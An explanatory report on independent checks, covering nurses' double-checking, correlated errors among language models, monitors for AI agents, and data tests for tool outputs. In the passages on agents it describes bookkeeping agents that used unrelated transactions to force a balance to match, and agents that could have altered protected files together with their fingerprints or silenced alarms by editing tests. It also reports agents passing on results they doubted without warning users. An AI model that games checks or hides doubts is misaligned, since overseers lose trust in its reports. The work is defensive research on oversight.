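Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 92.5% of these and an independent check on only 36 (1.0%). The rest had an incomplete check or none. Double-checked doses had 11% lower odds of an error, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so double-checking may not have helped. With only 36 independent checks, the result is almost no evidence about whether independent checking works.

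For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and did so 26% of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Perhaps nurses paid more attention to a check they had chosen to make, or perhaps more careful nurses asked for one more often. Westbrook and colleagues observed normal work and did not assign the checks at random, so they can't separate these explanations. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses checked.

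Other research is inconclusive. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies of very uneven quality. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three of the 13 were good. Of those three, one found a significant link between double-checking and fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

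Zhao and colleagues also reviewed ten studies of what affects whether nurses carry out double checks as required. Common obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Each nurse may also rely on the other to be careful, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, a nurse explained why repeating a check seemed pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

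Second reviewers can catch far more errors when they are told exactly what to check. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, lists a simulation in which second nurses used a checklist to look for medicines meant for the wrong patient. They detected 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Both cases included a second nurse, so the difference came from the specific instruction.

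ISMP Canada, which works on medication safety, distinguishes two causes of error. Some errors arise in one person's mind, such as a slip in mental arithmetic, and a second person is unlikely to repeat them. Others come from the task itself, such as misreading a label with a badly printed decimal point, and both people are likely to make them. Citibank's software caused the second kind of error.

### How shared mistakes weaken a second review

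A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. When *r* is 0, knowing that one reviewer missed an error doesn't help predict whether the other did. When *r* is 1, they miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The first term is the share of errors both reviewers would miss if their mistakes were independent, and the second is the extra share they miss because their mistakes are correlated. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, the formula gives these results.

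| Correlation *r* | Errors that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Independence can matter more than skill. Two reviewers who each miss only 10% of errors, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5, would together miss 5.5%, more than the 4% that two weaker but independent reviewers would miss.

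Adding more reviewers may not help either. If 100 out of 900 errors come from a confusing screen that misleads everyone, and each reviewer independently misses a tenth of the other 800, one reviewer misses 180 errors, or 20%. Two reviewers both miss 108, or 12%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. A third reviewer reduces this only to about 101, because all three miss the 100 errors from the screen. If reviewers with the same 20% miss rate were fully independent, a third would reduce the share they all miss from 4% to 0.8%.

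### Language models make many of the same mistakes

Developers already use the maker–checker split for agents that write software. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 published specifications for agents that repeat a task until it passes a check. Most relied on a fixed test or rule, but 22% relied mainly on a model's judgment. Macedo recommends having a different model make such judgments, so that no agent approves its own work. This helps less when the two models make similar mistakes.

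*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Still, the models shared enough errors to distort a review.

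The researchers showed this by using one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model scored weaker models too highly because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A stronger reviewer should make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes may therefore be more like those of a strong agent.

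Kim and colleagues' 60% figure is how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, while *r* in the formula is the correlation between two reviewers' failures on the same items. If a reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's, an error gets through only if the reviewer is also wrong and gives the same answer. Suppose both models are wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The reviewer is then wrong on 60% of the agent's errors. If the two models' answers match on 60% of those, the comparison misses 36% of the agent's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both conditions in one measure. Among pairs of answers with at least one wrong, it counts those where both models gave the same wrong answer.

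Newer results also give little reason to rely on a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though with 15 models some of those answers could be lucky guesses. The weaker models may also have pulled down the vote. A developer would do better to get more evidence when models disagree than to let the majority decide.

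*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Those correlations can't be used directly in the formula either, because an event that surprises every forecaster makes all their errors larger. These experiments also had models answer questions, not review an agent's work. A reviewer with tools might do better, depending on what information the tools provide.

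### A monitor that reads the same tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues, whose experiments with truncated data appeared earlier, had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitor their four agents. In an early version, they asked the monitor whether each final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The monitor could flag suspicious answers but had no way to find the right ones.

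In the final version, ordinary code did most of the checking:

1. It looked for the answer's main values in the tool outputs.
2. If the answer contained no value that it could check, it asked the agent to restate the result.
3. It recalculated sums, averages and counts from the rows that the agent had retrieved.
4. Only then did the monitor model judge whether the agent had answered a different question from the one the user asked.

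After a veto, the agent could revise its answer once. The monitor model also watched the agent's steps and could send it corrections, but only after an error had appeared. Across all the faults, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share of fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

The monitor helped much less when a tool returned truncated data. Fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code checks alone did not reduce them. The agent in the earlier example reported revenue of 32,000 because it had received half the rows. Adding up those rows again gives 32,000, so the recalculation confirms the wrong answer. Truncation also produced no error message to trigger the monitor, which never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

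### Giving the checker its own evidence

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested what happens when the checker gets separate evidence, using a simulated local power grid with many solar installations. An agent asks to let some of them produce more power, which would raise the voltage on nearby lines. Software called a *gate* predicts the new voltage, then approves the request if the voltage stays within 105% of the normal level and rejects it otherwise.

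The agent and an ordinary gate both estimate the present voltage partly from data that the solar installations report. Suppose an attacker falsifies those reports so that the voltage seems to be 103% when it is really 104%, and a request would add 1.5 points. The gate predicts 104.5% and approves the request, but the real voltage rises to 105.5%. The gate would reject the request if it had the 104% reading from a customer's electricity meter, which the attacker doesn't control.

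Xia compared several gates under such an attack.

| How the gate checked the request | Unsafe requests it approved |
|---|---|
| Used the same data as the agent | 95% |
| Asked the solar installations for readings again and compared them with its estimate | 94% |
| Compared separate meter readings with its estimate | 58% |
| Recalculated the final voltage from the separate meter readings | 3.2% |

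Asking the same source again barely helped, because the attacker repeated the false values. Comparing the meters with the estimate missed many attacks, because the attacker could keep the difference within ordinary meter error. Mixing the meter readings into the estimate was also much weaker than recalculating from them. The false reports still influenced the mixed estimate, so the separate reading has to be able to override the original data.

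Making the limit stricter worked less well than checking separate evidence. With a safety margin of one percentage point, the ordinary gate still approved 22% of unsafe requests under attack, and it rejected every safe request even without an attack. The complete version of the new gate, which also tried out part of a request before approving the rest, approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under attack and rejected 22% of safe ones without an attack. All the requests were close to the limit by design, so false rejections should be rarer in normal use.

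The new gate's evidence was less independent than it seemed, because the gate still used the power output that the installations reported to predict the rise in voltage. An attacker who exploited this got 87% of unsafe requests approved. Xia repaired the gate by starting from the grid operator's own output limits, which cut the figure to 20% against attacks designed for the repaired gate. Mistakes in the operator's records were another weakness. If the records placed an installation on the wrong electrical phase (one of the grid's three circuits), the meter readings had the same wrong label. In those cases, the complete gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary gate.

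Another experiment separates the two purposes of four-eyes review. The agents could send their settings to the gate, which issued a token for the exact settings it accepted. In one condition the token was optional, and in the other the grid acted only on requests with a matching token. Requiring the token stopped all 72 violations by a simple script that never used the gate. It did not reduce violations by two Claude models, which used the gate almost every time anyway. Nearly all their violations came from settings that the gate had wrongly accepted, and preventing those errors would take better evidence.

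### Two separately written checkers

Another way to look for mistakes in a checker is to write it twice. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, did this for programs called *solvers*, which can answer questions such as whether an attacker could reach a protected file. A solver can show the route if the answer is yes, but there is no route to inspect if the answer is no, so it also produces a *certificate*, a proof that another program can check step by step.

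For example, suppose *x* and *y* can each be true or false, and a solver reports that no choice satisfies these four conditions:

- *x* or *y* is true
- *x* is true or *y* is false
- *x* is false or *y* is true
- *x* or *y* is false

The certificate first shows that *x* must be true, because if *x* were false, the first condition would require *y* to be true and the second would require it to be false. But if *x* is true, the last two conditions conflict over *y* in the same way. The certificate lists the conditions used at each step, so the checker only has to follow the argument.

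AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. For nearly every certificate format, separate agents wrote two checkers with different programming and proof tools. Comparing the two checkers for one format exposed six differences in how they read their input. One input reader had no second version, and when reviewers planted 18 mistakes in it, the original tests missed 15, including three that could have let a false result pass. One of these treated "greater than" as "greater than or equal to".

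Reviewers also found problems that the automatic checks had missed. One program checked that the questions sent to the solver meant what the agents intended. It reported complete success before each of six reviews, but the work failed four of them. In the fourth, a reviewer wrote an example that two programs divided into symbols differently, which led the system to certify a false claim. The agents fixed the fault and kept the example as a permanent test.

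Philipp acknowledges that the reviews and checkers were not fully independent. The agents worked in separate sessions, but almost all of them used the same model, and the agents that wrote the second checkers also read the definitions behind the first. Using different proof tools makes it less likely that both checkers contain the same faulty proof, but both can still correctly implement the same wrong definition. Xia cites a similar problem in software written by people. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

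The agents were also not fully separated from the tools that protected the definitions, because both ran under the same computer account. An agent could therefore have changed a protected file and then changed the stored fingerprint used to detect the change. To prevent this, a developer should keep the reviewer's credentials and records outside the agent's control.

### What must differ between the agent and its reviewer

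Suppose a second reviewer checks the agent's claim that the library has 18,412 books in Portuguese from 2024. The developer can make this reviewer different from the agent in several ways.

| What differs | How the reviewer could check the count | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A new copy of the same model gets only the user's question and runs its own search | It may also send `lang=pt` |
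| Model | A model from another company runs its own search | It may guess the same field name, and the service will not object |
| Method | A program compares the fields in the query with those in the service's manual | The manual may be out of date |
| Evidence | The reviewer compares the count with the library's separate purchase records | The purchase records may leave out donated books |

A separate context prevents the agent's explanation from influencing the reviewer. The harness should record the reviewer's answer before showing it the agent's, for the same reason that auditors may send a bank a blank form. These measures protect against slips and priming, but a new copy of the model has the same tendencies as the original. Another company's model may help with some of those, though research on shared errors suggests that the benefit is uncertain and may shrink as models improve.

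A different method can catch errors that both models would make. For example, a program can compare field names without any information about books, and code found many of the fabricated values in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments. But a program can't recover rows that the tool never returned, and neither can a fresh context or a better model, so the reviewer needs separate evidence for those rows.

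Independent evidence takes time and money to gather, so a developer will have to choose where to use it. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks only in higher-risk situations, which for an agent would include large payments and changes it can't undo. In other cases, a reviewer who reads the same evidence can still catch copying errors, but the harness should record what the reviewer looked at, because users learn much more from "approved after reading the same search result" than from "approved by two agents".

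## What do data engineers test, and would the same tests catch a wrong tool result?

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one job, so gathering separate evidence for each would take too long. Data engineers also handle too much data to investigate item by item. They run *data pipelines*, programs that collect data from several sources, convert it to a common format and load it into a central store, often every night. The pipeline runs data tests on each new batch.

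Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, use the example of a video service. Its streaming servers log who watched what, when and on which device. A pipeline loads the logs into a central store, where another program uses them to recommend films. If a bug makes the servers record the wrong customer, the logs may still load normally, and the only sign of trouble may be worse recommendations.

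The table gives an example of each common type of test for these logs.

| Test | Example condition |
|---|---|
| Structure and type | Every row has the expected columns, and the start time is a valid date and time |
| Missing values | Every row has a customer number |
| Uniqueness | No two rows have the same customer, country, device and title |
| Allowed range | The priority is either "hi" or "lo", and no count is negative |
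| References | Every customer number appears in the table of customers |
| Freshness | The newest row is less than 24 hours old |
| Row count | The batch has as many rows as the machines sent |
| Drift (a change from the usual pattern) | The number of new rows is close to its past average |

### How engineers write tests and how software suggests them

Schelter and colleagues built Deequ, a library of data tests, at Amazon. An engineer writes a condition such as `isComplete("customerId")`, and the software works out what to calculate, here the share of rows with a customer number. A test can also use outside information. In the video example, the test gets the number of films on offer from another service and checks that the logs don't contain more different titles than that.

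In the sample results, the priority column fails because only 83.3% of rows contain "hi" or "lo". The uniqueness test also fails, with a score of 99.67%. The machines may have written some rows twice, or some customers may have watched a film twice on the same device, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Deequ can suggest tests from existing data:

- If a column has no gaps, it suggests requiring a value in every row.
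- If a column has gaps, it estimates how complete the column normally is and suggests the low end of that estimate as the minimum. For a column with values in 950 of 1,000 rows, the minimum would be roughly 93.5%.
- If a column contains only a few different values, it suggests rejecting any value it has not seen before.

These suggestions can be wrong. If only phones and televisions appear in the existing logs, the last rule will reject the first record from a customer who uses a tablet, so Schelter and colleagues leave the final choice of tests to a person.

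Google uses a similar approach. *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper, describes a system with which hundreds of Google product teams checked several petabytes of data a day. A public version, TensorFlow Data Validation, compares each batch with a *schema*, a description of the expected columns and values. It reports problems such as missing columns, out-of-range values and wrong types, according to TensorFlow's description of the library. A developer then either corrects the data or changes the schema (TensorFlow, 2018). If the software reports "tablet" as a new value, for example, somebody has to know whether the company now supports tablets.

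### How England lost 15,841 COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020 Public Health England, the agency that collected COVID-19 test results, left 15,841 positive cases out of its daily figures over eight days. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that the patients had received their results as usual. But the cases had not reached the contact tracers, whose job was to warn people the patients might have infected.

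*Excel*, a BBC report (Kelion, 2020), traced the loss to an old spreadsheet format. Commercial laboratories sent their results as plain text files, which an automatic process at the agency copied into Excel templates for upload to a central system. The templates used the XLS format, which dates from 1987 and allows only about 65,000 rows. Each test result took up several rows, so a template could hold about 1,400 cases, and the process left out any beyond that.

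A row-count test between the laboratory's file and the central system would have caught this. If a laboratory sent 2,000 cases and only 1,400 arrived, the test would find 600 missing and stop the transfer, much as an accountant's control total reveals a missing invoice. The software would have to count cases instead of spreadsheet rows, since one case takes several rows. It would also have to count the cases that reached the central system, because a count of the text file alone would show none missing.

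Most of the other tests would probably have passed. The cases that did arrive could have had the right columns, no missing values and plausible dates, and new files kept coming. A drift test might also have passed, because infections were rising and the loss could have made the daily total look steady instead of low. Yet the total reported on 30 September should have been 3,049 higher, according to TechRadar's *Outdated Excel spreadsheets caused thousands of positive Covid-19 tests to be lost*.

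The agency then split the results into smaller batches so that no template would reach the limit. This fixed the known problem but would not reveal cases lost for another reason.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the error caused. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) compared areas of England that had more missing cases with areas that had fewer, and linked the error to more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 deaths. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) followed the recorded contacts of individual patients. It found an average delay of three days and a limited effect on health, with no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths. Its records could not include infections among people the patients never reported, and some of its researchers worked for the agency's successor.

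### Applying the tests to a tool output

If the agent asked the library catalogue for the records of all Portuguese books from 2024, instead of just their number, the harness could test the list before the agent read it.

| Test | Condition | Silent fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and type | Each record has an ID, a title and a whole-number year | The service returned a saved error page |
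| Missing values | Each record gives a language | Software between the agent and the catalogue dropped that field |
| Uniqueness | No ID appears twice | The service sent the same page of results twice |
| Allowed range | Every year is 2024 and every language is Portuguese | The service ignored one of the conditions |
| References | Every publisher number appears in the list of publishers | The service mixed in numbers from an older system |
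| Freshness | The service updated its records today | A cache returned last month's records |
| Row count | The list is as long as the total that the service reports | The service sent only the first 100 records |
| Drift | The list is about as long as it was last week | Part of the catalogue has disappeared |

The range test would catch the ignored language condition, because most of the 18,412 records would show another language. In the original example, however, the agent asked only for a count. The reply, 18,412, is a non-negative whole number smaller than the number of records in the catalogue. It contains no languages to test, so the harness would not reject it.

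A developer can make this output easier to test by having the agent request the first 20 records along with the count. Only 307 of the 18,412 books are in Portuguese, so the first 20 would almost certainly include books in other languages unless the service sorted them by language.

The row-count test also works only if the reported total is correct. If the service sends 100 records and wrongly reports a total of 100, the test passes. A result of exactly 100 or 1,000 records is still suspicious, because services often limit lists to round numbers. The harness could then request the next page.

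### What an audit of scientific tools found

ToolUniverse is a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. Its *wrappers* are small programs that pass an agent's request to a database and convert the reply. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for information that goes missing or changes meaning between the database and the agent's answer.

The researchers had an AI agent compare each database's website, manuals and programming interface, and list possible failures. Another agent then ran queries designed to trigger them. Two of the researchers checked the results for 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. They traced 52 of the failures to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to the wrappers. The most common problem was missing data or fields, which occurred 38 times.

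The examples show where data tests would help:

- EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy data, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search through its wrapper returns at most 1,000. A row-count test could reveal this if the service also reported the full total.
- The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, drops several measures of genome quality. A missing-value test would catch this only if the developer knew that the fields should be there. Software that learned its tests from the wrapper's past replies would never have seen those fields.
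- Expression Atlas returns measurements of gene activity without their units. Every number can be present and within range, yet the agent has to guess what it means.
- ChIP-Atlas shortens "phospho-SMAD3" to "SMAD3", which removes the information that the protein carries a phosphate group. "SMAD3" is a valid name, so it passes a test of allowed values.

Some failures happened after the data reached the agent. One ChIP-Atlas score equals −10 × log₁₀(*q*), where a smaller *q* means stronger statistical evidence. A score of 500 means *q* is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the agent read the 500 as a raw count. No test of the number itself could have caught this misreading.

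The audit doesn't show how often scientific tools fail, because Singh and colleagues chose 15 databases whose documentation suggested problems and wrote the test cases to look for those problems. They also counted features that exist on a database's website but not in its programming interface. A missing feature limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't necessarily make a reply wrong.

### Learning tests from successful runs

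Writing tests by hand for hundreds of tools would be slow. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah used software to learn the tests from runs without injected faults. The software records which fields each tool always returns and what type of value they contain. It also looks for five kinds of pattern and accepts a pattern only if it holds in every example.

| Pattern | Minimum evidence | Example |
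|---|---|---|
| The result repeats a value from the request | 2 examples | A request for order 512 returns order 512 |
| A number is always positive | 3 examples | A price |
| A field takes only a few values | 4 examples with at most 8 different values | An order is "pending" or "delivered" |
| Two numbers follow a straight-line formula | 4 examples with at least 3 different values | The total is the price of the goods plus $5 delivery |
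| Two dates come in a fixed order | 2 examples | A flight leaves before it arrives |

The software learned 15,041 conditions from 400 runs in under two seconds, without a language model. In a test with artificial faults, these conditions caught 79.6% of the faulty results and wrongly flagged 1.39% of the correct ones. An earlier version that relied only on the expected format caught 55% and wrongly flagged 18%.

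Some of the learned conditions rest on very few examples. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, estimate the false-alarm rate of a learned condition as

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of correct results on which the condition has held. After three positive prices, the estimate is 20%. It takes 98 examples to bring it down to 1%. This is a cautious starting estimate for a condition with little history, and what the field means matters too. A price will probably stay positive, but an account balance may not.

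The monitor did worse on faults based on real incidents, written by someone who had not seen the kinds of condition the software could learn. It caught about 46% of them, including 25 of the 30 that broke a rule about structured values but only 6 of the 27 hidden in plausible text. The 46% is probably a better guide for a developer than the 79.6%, because real faults won't be chosen to match the tests.

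Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran the conditions on 53,078 recorded replies from 427 public tools and flagged 0.80% of the replies. Some were error messages marked as successes, and others were results with missing fields. The researchers did not check every flag, so we don't know how many were real faults.

### Why a plausible wrong number passes

Schelter and colleagues give an example of an error that data tests miss. A product's colour is listed as "blue" when the product is red. A test that checks for allowed colours would reject "XL" but accept "blue".

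Numbers have the same problem. Suppose past searches of the library catalogue returned counts between 12 and 21,000. A range test based on those searches accepts both 307 and 18,412, because it only checks whether a count is normal, not whether it is correct for this search. Narrowing the range to exclude 18,412 would also reject correct answers to other searches.

A drift test could help if the agent ran the same search every week. After several weeks of counts near 300, a count of 18,412 would stand out. But if the service had ignored the language condition from the start, the test's baseline would be about 18,000, and it would raise an alarm when somebody fixed the fault and the correct count appeared.

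Comparing several fields in the same record can catch some errors that look plausible. Deequ can train a small model to predict one column from others, such as a customer's country from the postcode and city. If a record pairs a Paris postcode with Brazil, the mismatch suggests an error even though each value is valid on its own. The catalogue gives only a count, so there is no other field to compare it with.

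Dip and colleagues tested learned conditions like those in *Outcome Monitors* on a catalogue that returned only counts. Agents had to find how many of 400 records met two or three requirements, but the catalogue sometimes ignored a requirement or made another silent error. The conditions raised an alarm in 3.5% of the faulty runs and 6.2% of the correct ones, so an alarm was no sign that the count was wrong. Extra queries whose answers must agree with one another worked much better.

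### How many alarms are real

Even a useful test can raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and 2% of the results are wrong. A test that catches 60% of the wrong results and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones would flag 12 wrong results and 49 correct ones.

- Of the 20 wrong results, it catches 12 and misses 8.
- Of the 980 correct results, it flags 49.

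The test raises 61 alarms, of which only 12, or about 20%, are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*w* × *c* ÷ [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*]

where *w* is the share of results that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong results that the test catches, and *f* is the share of correct results that it flags. The table applies the formula to the published detection rates, again assuming that 20 of 1,000 results are wrong.

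| Test | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Outcome Monitors, artificial faults | 16 | 14 | 54% |
| Earlier version that checked only the format | 11 | 176 | 6% |
| Outcome Monitors, faults based on incidents | 9 | 14 | 40% |
| Learned conditions on Dip and colleagues' counts | 1 | 61 | 1% |

These comparisons are rough because the row for incident-based faults assumes the same false-alarm rate as the row for artificial faults, and the last row treats each of Dip and colleagues' runs as one call. Even so, the false-alarm rate clearly matters a lot. The format-only version catches over half of the faults, but someone would have to investigate about 17 alarms to find each real fault.

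If 0.2% of the results were wrong, the test in the first row would raise about 51 alarms, only one of them for a real fault. Adding tests can also increase false alarms. If 20 independent tests each wrongly flag 1% of correct results, about 18% of correct results will fail at least one.

In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe a method for detecting bad data. On average, its alarms were real 2.1 times as often as those of an earlier method. They tested it at one large technology company, so the improvement may differ elsewhere.

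### Warnings, errors and quarantine

Data teams treat some alarms as more serious than others. In the video example, a batch causes a warning if its size is more than three standard deviations from the past average, and an error if it is more than four. (The standard deviation measures how much a number usually varies.) If the average is 100,000 rows and the standard deviation is 2,000, a batch of 93,000 rows causes a warning and one of 91,000 causes an error.

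If daily sizes followed a normal distribution, a healthy pipeline would cross the warning limit about once a year and the error limit about once every 43 years. Real data often have weekly patterns or long-term growth, which can make fixed limits less reliable. Deequ therefore lets engineers test the change since the previous batch or use their own forecasting method.

When a batch fails a test, the pipeline can automatically notify an engineer and *quarantine* the batch, which means storing it separately so that other programs don't use it. *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2018) describes both responses. Because the pipeline doesn't delete the rejected data, the engineer can still inspect them.

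An agent's harness could copy this arrangement:

| Test result | What the harness does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Gives the agent the result | All records are in Portuguese and the list is complete |
| Warning | Gives the agent the result with a note about the failed test and other tools it could use | The list is much longer than last week |
| Error | Stores the result but keeps it out of the agent's answer until other evidence confirms it | The list contains 100 records but the service reports 307 |

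The right level depends on how often the test is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. In the example with 61 alarms, blocking every flagged result would hold back 49 correct ones. That may be acceptable before a large payment but not during an ordinary search, where the agent could try another tool instead. Trying another tool takes little effort, even if most of the alarms are false.

A warning about a faulty tool result seems to help an agent more when it names other tools. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their monitor on 80 multi-step tasks in which a tool returned faulty results. Across four models, agents completed 10.9% of the tasks without the monitor and 28.1% with it. In a separate experiment, warnings without a list of alternative tools gave no measurable benefit, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Most tasks still failed with the full warning,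 so developers shouldn't assume that a warned agent will recover.

False warnings can also do damage. In 114 runs with no injected fault, the agents completed 74 tasks with or without the monitor. But five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it, although some of these differences may have been due to chance.

The agent should not be able to change the tests. Data engineers sometimes need to add a new value to a schema, but an agent that could do this might silence an alarm by declaring the suspicious value normal. The bookkeeping agents did something similar when they used unrelated transactions to make a balance match. The harness can let the agent propose a change and explain why, while a person decides whether to accept it.

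## Is it enough to instruct an agent to check, or must software enforce the result?

In each of these professions, a failed check has a consequence. A fact-checking desk cuts or rewrites a claim it can't support. An auditor who can't confirm one balance may issue a *qualified opinion*, stating that the accounts are fair except for that item. A bank's approver refuses the payment, and a data pipeline quarantines the batch. Without such a consequence, a check can find a problem and change nothing. *Rolling Stone*'s checker noticed that nobody had interviewed Ryan, but she left the decision to the reporter and editor, who kept the passage.

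Developers of agents have to decide whether the model or the harness, the software that runs it, controls what happens after a failed check. They can prompt the model to check its results, or have software attach a warning to a suspicious result, but both leave the model to decide whether to use the result. Alternatively, the harness can hold back a result that fails.

### Agents often report results they have questioned

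In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools and corrupted the tools' output. The *adoption rate* is how often an agent that received the wrong content used it in its final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Task | Corruption | Adoption rate | Override rate |
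|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Answer 418 factual questions | A plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the present one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent (a second model that summarises documents) | Summarise 45 papers and novels | A false claim in place of a main point | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Solve 300 arithmetic problems | The result multiplied or divided by up to 2, with its sign reversed in half the problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

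The override rate is the more worrying figure, because an agent has good reason to rely on a tool for answers it doesn't have. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After receiving corrupted search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit. Agents adopted the wrong answer 12.6% of the time even when the search results made substitutions like "11" for the German chancellor's name.

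Stronger models were also affected. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. Newer models may do better.

Some agents reported a wrong number after writing that it looked wrong. In the runs where two Qwen models reported a corrupted arithmetic result, their full reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and included the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. The reasoning summaries from two GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 14% and 4% of such runs, though a summary may omit doubts the model expressed.

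Agents rarely told users about these doubts. In the search and arithmetic runs where agents adopted corrupted content, 4.2% of final answers contained a warning, and one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, wrote two thirds of those warnings.

### What instructions and labels changed

Yang and colleagues then added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The table shows how often the models adopted the plausible wrong results.

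| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with what you already know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| If the result conflicts with what you know, seek other evidence with the tool | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Tell the user about conflicting evidence | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

When the tools worked properly, the comparison instruction lowered average accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% for search and from 68.1% to 63.7% for the sub-agent. The instruction to seek other evidence caused no such drop on average, so Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. Even with that instruction, agents adopted most of the wrong search results.

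The experiment's design limited what a second query could reveal. The researchers inserted the same wrong answer into the results of later searches, and the code executor changed every number by the same factor, so repeating a calculation gave the same wrong answer. An agent could have exposed the faulty executor by testing it on a sum whose answer it already knew. If the factor was 1.5, 2 + 2 would have returned 6.

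Labelling search results by reliability also helped a little. When the prompt told agents to consider the labels, a "low" label reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "high" label left it at 74.9%. Without that instruction, labels made no clear difference. A bigger problem is that somebody has to know a result is unreliable before labelling it, and a silent fault may go unnoticed.

Changing the models themselves was no more successful. Training on pairs of good and bad responses reduced adoption of wrong search results in all three models, but by at most 4.7 points. In the arithmetic task, a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to distinguish correct from corrupted numbers that the model had accepted, almost without error. Yet when the researchers adjusted that activity to discourage adoption, the best result was that one model adopted 45% of wrong numbers instead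 of 58%, and its accuracy rose only from 23% to 29%.

### A check that can prove a count wrong

Dip and colleagues, whose tests of learned conditions appeared in the previous section, also built a harness called SilentGuard. It sends extra queries to the same service and checks whether the answers are consistent, instead of asking the model whether a count looks right.

Suppose a database holds 120 human tissue samples, 30 of them from the liver, and an agent queries it for the number of human liver samples. The harness also queries it for the number of human samples not from the liver and the total number of human samples.

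| Query | Working service | Service that ignores the tissue condition |
|---|---|---|
| Human and liver | 30 | 120 |
| Human and not liver | 90 | 120 |
| Sum of these two | 120 | 240 |
| All human samples | 120 | 120 |

Every human sample either is or isn't from the liver, so the first two counts must add up to the last. For any conditions *A* and *B*, if *N* is the count that the service returns,

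*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

This relation is an *invariant*, meaning it must hold whatever the numbers are. The faulty service breaks it because 240 does not equal 120.

The harness has to repeat the test for each condition. Suppose the database has 400 samples from all species, 50 of them from the liver, and the service ignores "human" instead. The test in the table then compares 50 + 350 with 400 and passes. Testing the "human" condition exposes the fault, because the service returns 50 liver samples for "human", 50 for "not human" and 50 with no species condition.

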